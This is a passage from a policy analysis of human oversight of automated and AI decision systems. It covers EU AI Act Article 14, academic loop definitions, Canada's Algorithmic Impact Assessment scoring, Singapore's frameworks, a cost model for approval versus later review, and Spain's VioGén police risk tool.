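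In July 2020 the group turned its guidelines into a self-assessment checklist, which the European Commission describes as a practical tool for developers and for organisations that use AI. A developer who follows the group's definitions could honestly say that a system with a timed veto has a human in the loop, but a buyer who knows only the ordinary meaning of the term would expect the system to wait for approval.

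### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 of the AI Act sets out what overseers must be able to do. The table matches each clause with the four roles in the benefits office. It is based on the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026.

| Clause | What it requires | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use | Mainly monitoring |
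| 14(2) | Oversight that aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | None in particular |
| 14(3) | Measures that suit the risks, autonomy and context, built in by the provider or left for the deployer to carry out | None in particular |
| 14(4)(a) | The ability to understand the system's capacities and limits, and to monitor it for anomalies | Monitoring |
| 14(4)(b) | Awareness of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | All, especially approval |
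| 14(4)(c) | The ability to interpret the output correctly | All |
| 14(4)(d) | The ability not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output | Approval, veto or after-the-fact review |
| 14(4)(e) | The ability to intervene, or to stop the system in a safe state | Monitoring |
| 14(5) | No action on a remote biometric identification until two people have confirmed it | Approval, by two people |

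A "provider" is the company that develops a system or has it developed, and a "deployer" is the organisation that uses it. Most duties in Article 14 fall on the provider, which must supply a system that people can oversee. Another article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The verbs in 14(4)(d) suit different arrangements. A caseworker can disregard a recommendation, which has no effect until she acts on it. She can override software that is about to stop a payment, but if the payment has already stopped, she can only reverse the decision. The clause lists these powers as alternatives and does not specify which kind of decision needs which. All of 14(4) applies only "as appropriate and proportionate".

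Apart from Article 14(5), nothing in the article specifies what happens if no person intervenes. A benefits office could let its software suspend payments automatically and still satisfy Article 14, provided that staff could understand the system, notice when it went wrong, and stop or reverse its decisions. The requirement for "human oversight" therefore does not guarantee that an official will approve each suspension, though other laws might forbid automatic suspensions.

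The stop button in Article 14(4)(e) has a similar limit. Halting a system that approves new claims leaves applicants unpaid, so the office would need another way to pay them before it could call the halted state safe.

#### Two people for a biometric match

The strictest rule, Article 14(5), covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by features such as their faces. Suppose a camera at a football stadium matches a visitor to a list of banned fans. Nobody may turn him away based on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it, so he is let in if neither of them responds.

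The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer adds less protection when both reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, they will both confirm only one false match in a hundred. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the pair will still confirm one in ten. Two people looking at the same blurred photograph will probably both confirm more than one in a hundred, even if they never speak.

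The European Commission's 2021 draft required only that two people verify and confirm the match. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) described them as "end-of-the-loop gatekeepers". The final version added that they must work separately and be competent, trained and authorised, but it also exempted law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person rule where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border guards are among the most likely users of such systems, and their mistakes can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception could remove the safeguard from the cases that need it most.

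### Dates, standards and guidance

Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it a few days before that date. The regulation cites late technical standards and unprepared national authorities as reasons for the delay.

Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for public benefits. For AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits office that installs its software in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design could therefore wait until August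 2030 to comply.

The European standards bodies are drafting a standard on human oversight. DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft for comment as *AI trustworthiness framework* in August 2026, and the comment period ended on 7 October. The draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. These general categories do not include prior approval, but a separate part on biometric identification covers technical means of blocking any match that nobody has reviewed.

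The draft also has sections on how quickly a person must react, what to do when real-time human intervention is technically impossible, how to avoid overloading overseers, and how to test for automation bias. These address the failures in Tempe and with Patriot more directly than the loop terms do. But alert-triggered intervention has the same weakness as remote assistance for driverless taxis, because the person hears only about problems the system detects.

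Until the standards are final, organisations can use interim advice. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), offers recommendations that it plans to update as standards and European Commission guidelines appear. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, questions the assumption that human operators can do the task and recommends giving them enough time for review. A draft international standard, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comment until February 2026.

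### Gates and switches

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) keep the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" but define them by cause instead of position. They distinguish the two by asking what would happen without the person.

A person is in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. Baum and Laux call this contribution "constitutive" and compare it to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default, but the person could prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux call this role "corrective" and compare it to a switch.

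A required sign-off is a gate, even if it is routine. If the sign-off is optional, someone who watches and lets a decision through makes no difference to that decision. Baum and Laux still see a point in the watching, because the person would have stopped a bad decision. Using the switch doesn't turn it into a gate. A caseworker who vetoes one suspension is a necessary cause of that family keeping its money, but she is still on the loop, because the other 199 suspensions go ahead without her.

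This is why Baum and Laux see a difference in kind between levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale. If the person is removed, the computer carries out none of its decisions at level 5 and all of them at level 6. The steps just below level 5 change how much the computer contributes to a choice that still needs a human act. The scale presents the step from 5 to 6 as one more increase in the computer's authority. Baum and Laux offer their distinction as an addition to the scale, not a replacement.

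They are right about the break, but moving from one side to the other does not always change the results. An approver who accepts everything and a supervisor who never vetoes anything produce the same decisions. Two switches can also differ more in practice than a gate and a switch do, for example when one supervisor has half a second to act and another has a day.

The definitions also don't cover mixed systems. Suppose the benefits software suspends payments automatically when the risk score is above 90, and asks for approval when it is between 70 and 90. The caseworker is not in the loop for the whole process, because some suspensions happen without her. She is not on the loop either, because that definition requires the process to reach a decision by default every time, and some cases wait for her. Baum and Laux would presumably treat the two groups of cases as separate processes, which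 works but leaves no single label for the whole system. Many AI agents are mixed, since they ask permission only for actions they class as consequential.

### Before, during and after a decision

Baum and Laux divide the on-the-loop role into three modes by when the person can act.

In the synchronous mode, a person can intervene before a particular decision takes effect, typically by watching the system in real time. In the asynchronous mode, a person later reviews logs or audits and changes how the system behaves in future, for example by adjusting its settings or having it retrained. In the anticipatory mode, a person sets limits before the system operates and need not watch it run.

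Recital 73 is one of the explanatory passages that precede the AI Act's articles. As reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, it calls for such limits where appropriate, in the form of built-in constraints that the system itself cannot override.

All software works within limits that someone chose in advance, so Baum and Laux add conditions to separate anticipatory oversight from ordinary design. The limits must concern a particular use of a system already in operation, and people must be able to inspect the results and revise the limits. They expect anticipatory oversight to matter most for AI agents that act too fast, or in too many places, for anyone to follow. Their example is a car that brakes in an emergency, when nobody can intervene in time but someone can adjust beforehand how sensitive the brakes are.

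| Arrangement in the benefits office | Baum and Laux's category |
|---|---|
| No payment stops until the caseworker approves | In the loop |
| She can veto each suspension until five o'clock the next day | On the loop, synchronous |
| She audits last month's suspensions and raises the score threshold | On the loop, asynchronous |
| A manager bars automatic suspension of anyone with a recent payslip, and reviews the rule each quarter | On the loop, anticipatory |
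| She restores one family's payment a week after it stopped | No clear category |

The veto counts as synchronous despite the long wait, because the person can still act before the decision takes effect. Baum and Laux call such cases "synchronous with latency" and give the example of a batch of decisions released only after someone has reviewed it. This is an awkward example of a veto, because the reviewer is a gate if nothing can be released before the review.

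The last row of the table is a more serious problem. The caseworker acts too late for the synchronous mode, but she changes one past decision, not the system's future behaviour. Article 14 lists the power to "reverse" an output, and HMRC staff used such a power when they reinstated thousands of Child Benefit awards. Treating the reversal as a new decision process with the caseworker as its gate would satisfy the definitions, but it would hide the connection between the wrongful suspension and its correction.

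#### Independent judgement

Baum and Laux separately distinguish two ways people form judgements with a machine. In a "complementary" arrangement, a person could in principle reach the same judgement without the machine, as when a judge sees a risk score but also weighs the facts of the case. In a "hybrid" arrangement, the judgement depends on how the machine presents the world, as when a surgeon operates using images that software projects onto the patient's body. They accept that the difference is one of degree.

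The distinction applies to both gates and switches. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care doctor who supervises an alarm system and, after years of using it, has learned to judge danger by the system's criteria. The doctor can still override the system but is less likely to notice dangers it misses. A caseworker who has never judged residence without a risk score would be in much the same position.

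### Does oversight have to be corrective?

Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor operations and intervene if necessary, so as to "substantially reduce AI-induced risks". They conclude that oversight always implies an on-the-loop role, so an overseer, in that role, is never a necessary link in the ordinary chain of decisions. A person can still be on the loop without meeting the definition of an overseer.

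On a plain reading, Article 14(5) is a counterexample. It requires the Act's oversight measures for remote biometric identification to ensure two confirmations before anyone acts. By Baum and Laux's own test, a required confirmation is a gate. They say they are not trying to explain the Act's own terms, but they also describe "statutory" human oversight as a form of the on-the-loop role, so it is fair to test the claim against the statute.

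They could reply that the relevant process is the matching of faces, not the action that follows. The stadium's software names the visitor by default, and the two reviewers correct it from outside. Their paper gives this reply some support, because it accepts that the label depends on where one draws the limits of the process. A driver who must confirm each lane change is in the loop for lane changes, but may be on the loop for a route that the car chooses by itself.

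But anyone could redescribe any approval this way. The benefits software also produces a recommendation by default, so the caseworker at level 5 would become a corrector of recommendations, and the break between levels 5 and 6 would disappear. Baum and Laux's requirement that a decision be effective seems meant to prevent this. Nobody may act on a match until the reviewers confirm it, so the match has no effect before then, and the reviewers are a gate.

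Baum and Laux also allow one person to hold both roles. A stadium reviewer might notice that the software keeps misidentifying people under certain lighting and report the pattern to the operator, which would be oversight in their sense. But Article 14(5) requires only the confirmation. Their claim fits the monitoring and stopping powers in 14(4) but is too broad for the whole article.

The narrower claim that a gate does not by itself make someone an overseer is sound. People who run a process are badly placed to judge it, because they have grown used to it and may have an interest in keeping it going. Where nobody else is available, Baum and Laux recommend adding an independent reviewer at a higher level to look for patterns across many decisions. They also suggest showing staff where their judgements differ from an independent benchmark.

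#### The contrast with data protection law

Baum and Laux use their distinction to compare the AI Act with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions with significant effects that are based "solely" on automated processing. They argue that, as worded, its test is whether a person was part of the decision, so someone who rubber-stamps the output could satisfy it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight to be effective, so a well-prepared person who can intervene may protect people better than an inattentive one who must approve each decision.

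That is plausible, but a gate protects some families however attentive the caseworker is, because those whose files she never reaches keep their payments. That protection disappears if her employer expects her to clear every file by the end of the day. The two laws also differ less than they seem to, because Kaminski, who co-wrote *Humans in the Loop*, has argued elsewhere that Article 22 already requires the human involvement to be meaningful.

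"Effective" oversight is also hard to verify. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds that the possible items on a checklist are endless, from the skills an overseer needs to the maximum length of a shift. An organisation could satisfy every item without reducing the risks much.

Measuring results leaves open how much improvement is enough. Suppose the software wrongly proposes to suspend 80 households and the caseworker's review reduces that to 70. She has prevented an eighth of the errors, but neither Article 14 nor Baum and Laux's term "substantially" settles whether that is enough. Baum and Laux acknowledge that there is no agreed measure of "safe enough".

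### The people outside the last decision

Crootof, Kaminski and Price, three US law professors, define a human in the loop as an individual involved in "a single, particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm". This is much broader than Baum and Laux's gate. It includes a doctor who chooses whether to use a diagnostic tool, and many people whom others would call "on the loop". The person need not be effective. Crootof and colleagues chose the definition because it matches how lawmakers tend to think, but argue that it misleads them.

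Their main objection is that it directs attention to whoever is present at the last step, although other people chose the training data, set the thresholds and decided to buy the system. As with the AMRAAM missile, whether anyone appears to be in the loop depends on how one describes the task. A lift has no human in the loop if its task is to travel to the requested floor, but if the task includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in the loop. Baum and Laux's definitions also depend on this description, but they at least require a writer to name the process first.

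A narrow definition also causes practical problems. Regulators may try to improve the work of the person at the last step, who can change little, and overlook the company that designed the system. Crootof and colleagues cite Reuben Binns and Michael Veale's argument that Article 22 can fail to cover automated steps that shape a later human decision. The EU's highest court has since held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. Finally, adding a person lets lawmakers appear to have acted while neglecting more useful rules.

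Such rules can also reward companies for keeping a person in place. In the US, some software that advises clinicians avoids regulation as a medical device if it is intended to let them independently review the basis for its recommendations. Duke University's developers worked with officials to make sure that Sepsis Watch, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, qualified as decision support rather than as a diagnostic device. This may have been a sensible design, but the exemption depends on what the developer intends clinicians to be able to do, even if busy clinicians don't do it.

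Liability can create a worse incentive, which is to hand control to a human just before a crash. US regulators found 16 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact. Anyone who looked only at the moment of collision would find a human in control. Crootof and colleagues suggest that Tesla may have wanted this result, though the timing alone cannot prove a motive.

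Crootof and colleagues call the underlying mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after the lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" that go back to Fitts. Policymakers assume that combining the two produces the best of both, and forget that the combination creates new problems, such as botched handovers. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify what the person is for. They list nine roles, including correcting errors, protecting the dignity of the person affected, taking responsibility, and slowing the process down.

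These purposes can require different arrangements. If a person is there to slow a process down, the process must not be able to continue without their approval. A person who is there to catch errors may do better with the power to intervene and a well-chosen sample of cases to review. An official who meets a claimant out of respect for the claimant's dignity may not correct any errors. Baum and Laux's test identifies a person's causal position, but legislators still have to decide what purpose that person should serve.

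### Humanwashing

Wilson and colleagues find no loop in decision systems and doubt that the loop terms are worth repairing. They think people still use the phrase "human in the loop" because it is reassuring. They call this use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are.

The lack of an actual loop matters little to Baum and Laux's definitions, which require only a process that produces an output. Their paper could replace "in the loop" with "gate" throughout without losing anything. The charge of humanwashing is harder to answer. A company whose staff click "approve" hundreds of times a day can truthfully advertise a human gate, and most customers would take that as a promise of careful review. Baum and Laux's separate definition of an overseer guards against this only if someone checks whether the staff meet it.

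Laws can encourage humanwashing too. Wilson and colleagues point out that when a rule covers only fully automated decisions, a company has a reason to mention a human but not to describe what that human does. They quote Ben Green, who reviewed more than 40 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Green argued that such policies create a loophole, because agencies can adopt flawed software and point to the person supervising it.

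Wilson and colleagues also cite Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of over a hundred studies, which found that people working with AI performed worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone. The losses occurred in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. Combinations also did worse when the AI was the stronger partner and better when the person was. This is good evidence against assuming that a human reviewer improves every system. Reviewers may still be useful, because a combination that falls short of the better partner can still outperform the other. An average over all decisions may also hide a reviewer's value in preventing a few very harmful errors.

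Wilson and colleagues advise anyone who sees the phrase "human in the loop" to ask whether the human helps train the system or takes part in its decisions. If the human takes part in decisions, they would also ask what effect the human has and what evidence supports the claim. A benefits office could begin to answer from its own records by counting how many proposed suspensions its caseworkers refuse and how many of those refusals turn out to be right. A refusal rate near zero could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is reading the files. To find out which, the office would have to reinvestigate some of the approved suspensions.

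## Canada and Singapore: choosing the human role from the stakes

The EU's AI Act mostly leaves open whether a person must approve a decision before it takes effect. Canada's federal government answers this question for its own departments in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A department scores the stakes of each system before using it, and a person must make the final decision if the score is above a certain level. New systems have had to comply since April 2020. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 after its fourth review, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

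The directive covers software that only helps an official decide, as well as software that decides alone. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes risk scores, summaries of a client's file and recommendations to refuse a benefit, even if an officer makes the final decision. A department cannot avoid the rules by adding a person who clicks "approve", though it might under a law that covers only fully automated decisions. But the directive doesn't bind the Canada Revenue Agency, the armed forces or national security systems, and it applies to systems from before April 2020 only if a department modifies them significantly.

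### From answers to levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current questionnaire, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The risk questions are worth up to 169 points: 55 for the data the system uses, 52 for the decision's impact, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and eight for the type of decision. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk may deduct 15% from its risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level.

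| Level | Score | Impact | How lasting the effects often are | Must a person make the final decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | Reversible and brief | No |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | No |
| III | 51–75% | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | Yes |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | Yes |

Decisions at levels III and IV thus require human approval. At levels I and II, a department may choose approval, a veto, monitoring or after-the-fact review. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the later amendments, kept this division. People would take part in quality assurance and be able to override decisions at the lower levels, and would review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness at the higher levels.

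The descriptions of reversibility and duration are only typical of each level. The score determines the level, so a system's effects may not match the description of its level. A system with the maximum 52 points for impact and none for anything else would score 31%, which is level II, so no person would have to make the final decision. A real system with such severe effects would probably also score points on other questions, for instance by using personal data, but it would need about 34 points from those questions to reach level III.

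The deduction can also remove the requirement for a human decision. A risk score of 98 points is 58% of the maximum, or level III. The deduction lowers it to about 83 points, or 49%, which puts the system at level II. Good safeguards may justify somewhat lighter requirements, but documentation and consultation do not make a decision easier to reverse. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must also choose the lowest-scoring option, so it scores an unknown risk as low.

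### An Employment Insurance system, scored

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* show how the points work in practice. The department pays Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit. When new information about a claim arrives, such as a corrected employment record, an officer may have to recalculate the benefit. About 300,000 of these tasks arise each year, but the number passed 1.7 million during the pandemic.

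The department trained a model to predict whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It planned to close the "no change" cases and send officers the ones more likely to change. Officers would check a random sample of the closed cases and recalculate any claim that the claimant asked about.

| Subject | The department's answers | Points |
|---|---|---|
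| Project | Without the system, service would not be timely or efficient | 2 |
| Type of decision | Social assistance | 1 |
| Role of the system | Partial automation, in support of an officer | 2 |
| Reversibility and duration | Reversible and brief | 2 |
| Effects on rights, dignity and privacy, health, economic interests, and the environment | Little or none in all five areas | 5 |
| Data | Personal information from several sources, links to other computer systems, and smaller items | 18 |
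| **Total** | | **30** |

This assessment appears to match an earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which had a maximum of 126 points. The system's 30 points were 24% of that maximum, which put it at level I. The department earned 29 of the 46 points for reducing risk, or 63%, too few to qualify for the deduction.

The data questions accounted for 18 of the 30 points, twice as many as the questions about the system's role and the decision's effects. That weighting may suit a privacy assessment, but it is an odd way to decide whether an officer should review a claim, because a decision based on a single public record can do far more harm than one based on very sensitive data.

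The department's score was also close to the next level. It answered that its clients were not "particularly vulnerable", although they had claimed unemployment benefit. A "yes" would have added three points and raised the score to 26%, which is level II. Public Services and Procurement Canada answered "yes" to the same question in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* for a tool that helps staff resolve government employees' pay problems. Both answers are defensible, since the claims in the first system were old and mostly finished, while some of the pay cases had waited more than a year. But the level can depend on the judgement of the department that wants to use the system.

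The department gave weak reasons for some of its answers. It justified saying that effects would be reversible and brief by writing that the model would reduce officers' workload. It used the same paragraph to explain why it expected little effect on rights, equality, dignity and privacy. Level I did not require an outside expert to review these answers.

#### The claims nobody opens

The department described the system as partial automation, which fits the claims the system sends to officers. For the claims it closes, humans review only a sample afterward, and the benefit stays the same by default. Someone owed more money would get it only if a spot check picked their file or if they asked.

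Claimants might not know to ask, because the rules at the time required no notice at level I. The 2024 draft proposed a plain-language notice at every level. A general notice would help, but claimants would still have to suspect that their own payment was wrong.

The department put the model's accuracy in identifying "no change" claims at 90%. This could mean that 90% of the cases it closes needed no change. If so, for every 100,000 closed cases, 10,000 people would have been due a higher or lower payment. Or it could mean that the model recognises 90% of the cases that need no change, which doesn't show how many of the others it closes by mistake. An official choosing between approval and later review needs to know which is meant. The department cited the figure only to explain its answer that economic effects would be small, so a different error rate would have changed the score only if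 it had led the department to change that answer.

#### What a level does not settle

A level sets a minimum, which a department can exceed. Strong safeguards reduced the pay tool's score from 54 points to 46, but either score puts it at level II. Staff nevertheless review the tool's analysis and decide every case themselves. The department says the tool cut the time spent on one type of case by an average of 22%. It would be useful to know how often staff rejected its advice, and whether they were right to.

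Scores from different editions are not comparable. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* put another Employment Insurance backlog system at level II with only 27 points. That assessment may have used an edition with a lower maximum, since the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that officials have repeatedly revised the scoring.

The current questionnaire is more detailed and covers how well a system performs for different groups of clients. Outside the score, the directive also requires departments to monitor results, and the 2024 draft added testing for accuracy and a record of every human override. The human role still doesn't depend on how many errors the reviewer would catch. The 2023 text required training courses at levels III and IV, but a reviewer can complete a course and still miss most errors. An override log records only the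 errors a reviewer noticed, so it can't show how many the reviewer missed.

### Singapore's matrix and its rules for agents

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework*, whose second edition appeared in 2020, is voluntary guidance aimed mainly at companies. An organisation rates the probability and severity of harm as high or low, without a points score, and uses the resulting two-by-two matrix to choose a human role. The choices are a human in the loop, who must act before a decision takes effect; a human "over the loop", who supervises and can take control when something unexpected happens; and a human out of the loop.

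The framework's example is an online shop that recommends products. The recommendations may often be poor, but customers can ignore them, so the severity is low and the shop can leave a human out of the loop. When harm is both likely and severe, the natural choice is to have a human approve each decision. The choice is harder for other combinations, such as a medical device that very rarely kills someone, where harm is unlikely but severe. The matrix alone doesn't determine whether a doctor should approve each of the device's decisions or supervise it.

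Singapore's matrix keeps probability and severity separate, whereas Parasuraman and colleagues multiplied them in 2000. It also uses the probability of error directly in choosing the human role, which Canada's score does not. But the matrix sets no numerical boundary between "high" and "low", so two companies with the same error rate could choose different boxes.

Singapore's framework mentions reversibility as a further consideration outside the matrix's two axes, along with whether people can obtain recourse and whether human involvement is feasible. In high-speed financial trading, for instance, a person could not approve each transaction in time. Canada's directive includes reversibility in the description of every level, but points for other factors can outweigh it.

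In January 2026 Singapore published a separate framework for AI agents. An agent may take dozens of steps to complete one task, and a single human role rarely suits all of them. The framework advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can access and do, and to set checkpoints where it must get human approval, particularly before high-stakes or irreversible actions. An agent in a benefits office might search records and draft letters freely but need the caseworker's approval to stop a payment or permanently delete a file.

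Requiring approval for specific actions instead of whole systems is an improvement, because it focuses the caseworker's attention where a mistake would be hard to undo. It works only if somebody has classified the actions correctly. For example, sending a letter could be classified as harmless even though it starts a 30-day deadline, after which the payment stops automatically.

The agent framework also says more about the people who approve. It warns of automation bias and recommends training overseers and auditing whether their oversight works. It doesn't set a minimum for how many errors they should catch, and neither it nor the 2020 matrix includes a way to weigh safety against speed.

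### When approval is worth the delay

A small model can make that trade-off explicit. It is an illustration with invented figures, not an estimate for any real office. It has five quantities:

- *p* is the share of automated decisions that are wrong.
- *H* is the harm from one wrong decision, in dollars.
- *c* is the share of errors that a reviewer catches.
- *r* is the share of the harm that nobody can undo by the time of a later review.
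- *d* is the cost of delaying one decision until a person approves it.

Assume that approval and after-the-fact review both cover every case, catch equally many errors and cost the same in staff time. Errors that the reviewer misses then do the same harm under either arrangement, *p*(1 − *c*)*H* per decision on average, so they don't affect the choice. Errors that the reviewer catches do no harm under approval. Under later review they still do the part that nobody can undo, which averages *pcrH* per decision. Approval avoids that harm but adds the delay to every decision, including the correct ones. It is therefore better when

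*p* × *c* × *r* × *H* > *d*.

Suppose that 2% of decisions are wrong, each error does $5,000 of harm, the reviewer catches 60% of errors, and half the harm is permanent. With no review, the average harm is $100 per decision. Later review reduces it to $70. Approval reduces it to $40 but delays the decision, so it is better than later review only if the delay costs less than $30 per decision.

The same software, with the same errors and the same reviewer, can need a different human role depending on whether it gives money or takes it away. If the software awards emergency grants, approval takes two days, and each day's wait costs an applicant $20, the delay costs the applicant $40. The office should therefore pay first and check afterwards. If the software suspends payments of $10 a day, the same two-day delay costs the office at most $20 per case, so the caseworker should approve each suspension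 first.

The break-even cost of delay changes with the reviewer and with how much harm is permanent.

| Share of errors caught | 10% of harm permanent | 50% of harm permanent | All harm permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 | $5 | $10 |
| 60% | $6 | $30 | $60 |
| 90% | $9 | $45 | $90 |

If a later review can undo all the harm, the threshold is zero and approval is never worth any delay. The case for approval is strongest when none of the harm can be undone, as when a missile has hit an aircraft. Even then, a reviewer who catches only one error in ten justifies a delay that costs at most $10. High stakes make an effective reviewer more important, but they don't ensure that the reviewer is effective. Canada's levels III and IV require a person without testing whether that person catches errors.

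#### Where the assumptions fail

The two kinds of review seldom catch the same share of errors. A caseworker who must approve 200 files by five o'clock may have a few minutes for each, and sees the software's recommendation first. A later reviewer may have more time, as well as complaints and documents that arrived after the decision. Suppose the approver catches 30% of errors and the later reviewer 60%, with the other figures unchanged. The average harm is then $70 either way, so approval has no advantage even if it causes no delay.

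Later review also rarely covers every case. The Employment Insurance department planned spot checks, which save staff time but leave most errors in place. If the office reviews only a tenth of decisions afterwards, it avoids $3 of harm per decision instead of $30. Full approval would avoid $60. The $57 difference is nearly twice the earlier threshold, but it now has to exceed the cost of delay plus the cost of reading the other nine-tenths of the files. At $20 a file, the extra reading averages $18 per decision, so approval is still worthwhile if the delay costs less than $39. At $50 a file, the limit is $12.

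The permanent share of the harm also depends on how soon a decision is reviewed. A family whose payment stops on Monday and resumes on Tuesday may lose almost nothing. After two months without payment, it may have borrowed money or missed the rent, and back pay will not undo all of that. If a quick review cuts the permanent share from 50% to 10%, the threshold falls from $30 to $6. An office that must decide quickly can still reduce the harm by reviewing its decisions sooner.

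The model leaves out reviewers' own mistakes, such as overturning correct decisions, which add errors under either arrangement. The model also treats each error as separate, although software tends to repeat one mistake across many similar cases. A later reviewer who compares a month of decisions may spot the pattern and have the software corrected, which lowers *p* for everyone afterwards. An approver who sees files one at a time could miss the pattern, unless somebody analyses the refusals.

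An office can measure some of these quantities before it chooses. It can have experienced staff reinvestigate a random sample of decisions to estimate *p*, then give the same files to ordinary reviewers under normal time pressure to estimate *c*. The harm and its permanent share are much harder to estimate, but this may not matter if the threshold stays far above or far below the cost of delay across all plausible values.

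### Rights and the people who bear the harm

The model adds together losses that fall on different people, which is a serious objection to it. With the original figures, an average of one in 50 decisions is wrong, and approval would prevent an expected $1,500 of permanent harm across the 50. If delay costs $31 per decision, or $1,550 in total, later review is better under the model. One household then bears a large loss so that 50 people can avoid a small one. Many people would reject that exchange, particularly if the household is poor and the delay is only an inconvenience.

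An average error rate can also hide a group for whom the software is nearly always wrong. In HMRC's expanded Child Benefit scheme, about 90% of the suspensions in Northern Ireland were wrong. With *p* at 90% and the other invented figures unchanged, the threshold rises from $30 to $1,350. An office that calculated the threshold separately for each region would have had a strong reason to require approval in Northern Ireland, but it would first have had to notice that region mattered.

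The office can include some of this in the figures. It could count a dollar of harm to a poor family as two dollars, which would double the threshold. A right works differently, because it may entitle someone to a hearing before they lose a benefit even when the hearing costs more than it saves.

American courts have faced this choice. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing later. The court weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's burden, a trade-off close to the model's. It treated the two cases differently partly because disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need. A welfare recipient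 might have nothing to live on while waiting for back pay, so more of the harm would be permanent.

Canada's directive treats rights both as a factor to be weighed and as a reason for a fixed requirement. Its questionnaire counts the effect on rights as one part of a total score. For the Employment Insurance system, that effect added one point, the same as the effect on the environment. But once a system reaches level III, a person must make the final decision, and a department can't waive this requirement by showing that delay is expensive.

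It is better to settle first when people are entitled to have a human make the decision or hear their case beforehand, and to use the cost comparison only for other decisions. For example, the benefits office might always require human approval before it cuts off a family's main income. It could use the cost comparison to decide whether to correct small overpayments automatically and check them later.

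## Police risk scores in Spain: how advice becomes the decision

Automation creep happens when a tool meant to advise gradually comes to decide, without anyone having chosen that change. A rule that a person must make the final decision can stay in force long after that person has stopped really deciding. A much-cited example is VioGén, which Spanish police have used since 2007 to assess how likely a man is to attack his partner or former partner again. The *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020), an official manual from the Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, describes the assessment as a help to the professional who decides. Officers reportedly accept VioGén's result about 95% of the time.

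### From the form to the protection

When police learn of a possible case, an officer fills in a form about the violence, the man, the woman and any children. The form covers 35 items, according to Baena's *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados* (2026). One question, quoted in The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), is whether the man has shown controlling behaviour.

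The current rules are in the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which took effect on 30 June 2025. Officers must complete the form themselves, check the woman's account against other sources where they can, and answer "don't know" as rarely as possible. They have to finish an assessment before she leaves the police station, whether or not she has made a formal complaint. They can then redo it until they send the file to the judge, which they must do within 72 hours.

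The software uses fixed thresholds to convert the answers into one of four risk levels, and it does not learn from past cases. Police must immediately provide the protection set for that level and all lower levels. The table combines examples from the instruction with Baena's case numbers.

| Level | Active cases, 31 August 2026 | Examples of compulsory protection | Next assessment due within |
|---|---|---|---|
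| Low | 89,016 | Emergency numbers, safety advice, contact by telephone or in person | 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 |
| Medium | 16,355 | Occasional police watch at her home, her workplace and her children's school | 30 days |
| High | 1,157 | Frequent random checks on the man's movements, and a request that he wear a tracking device | 7 days |
| Extreme | 21 | Permanent police protection in person | 72 hours |

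An officer may raise the risk level because of signs that the form does not cover, but may not lower it. The instruction describes the officer as making the final decision, in agreement or disagreement with the software, but in practice the automatic level applies unless the officer raises it. Officers can still end protection by closing a low-risk case if no court measures are in force, they have been in contact with the woman, and they judge that the conditions for another attack are absent.

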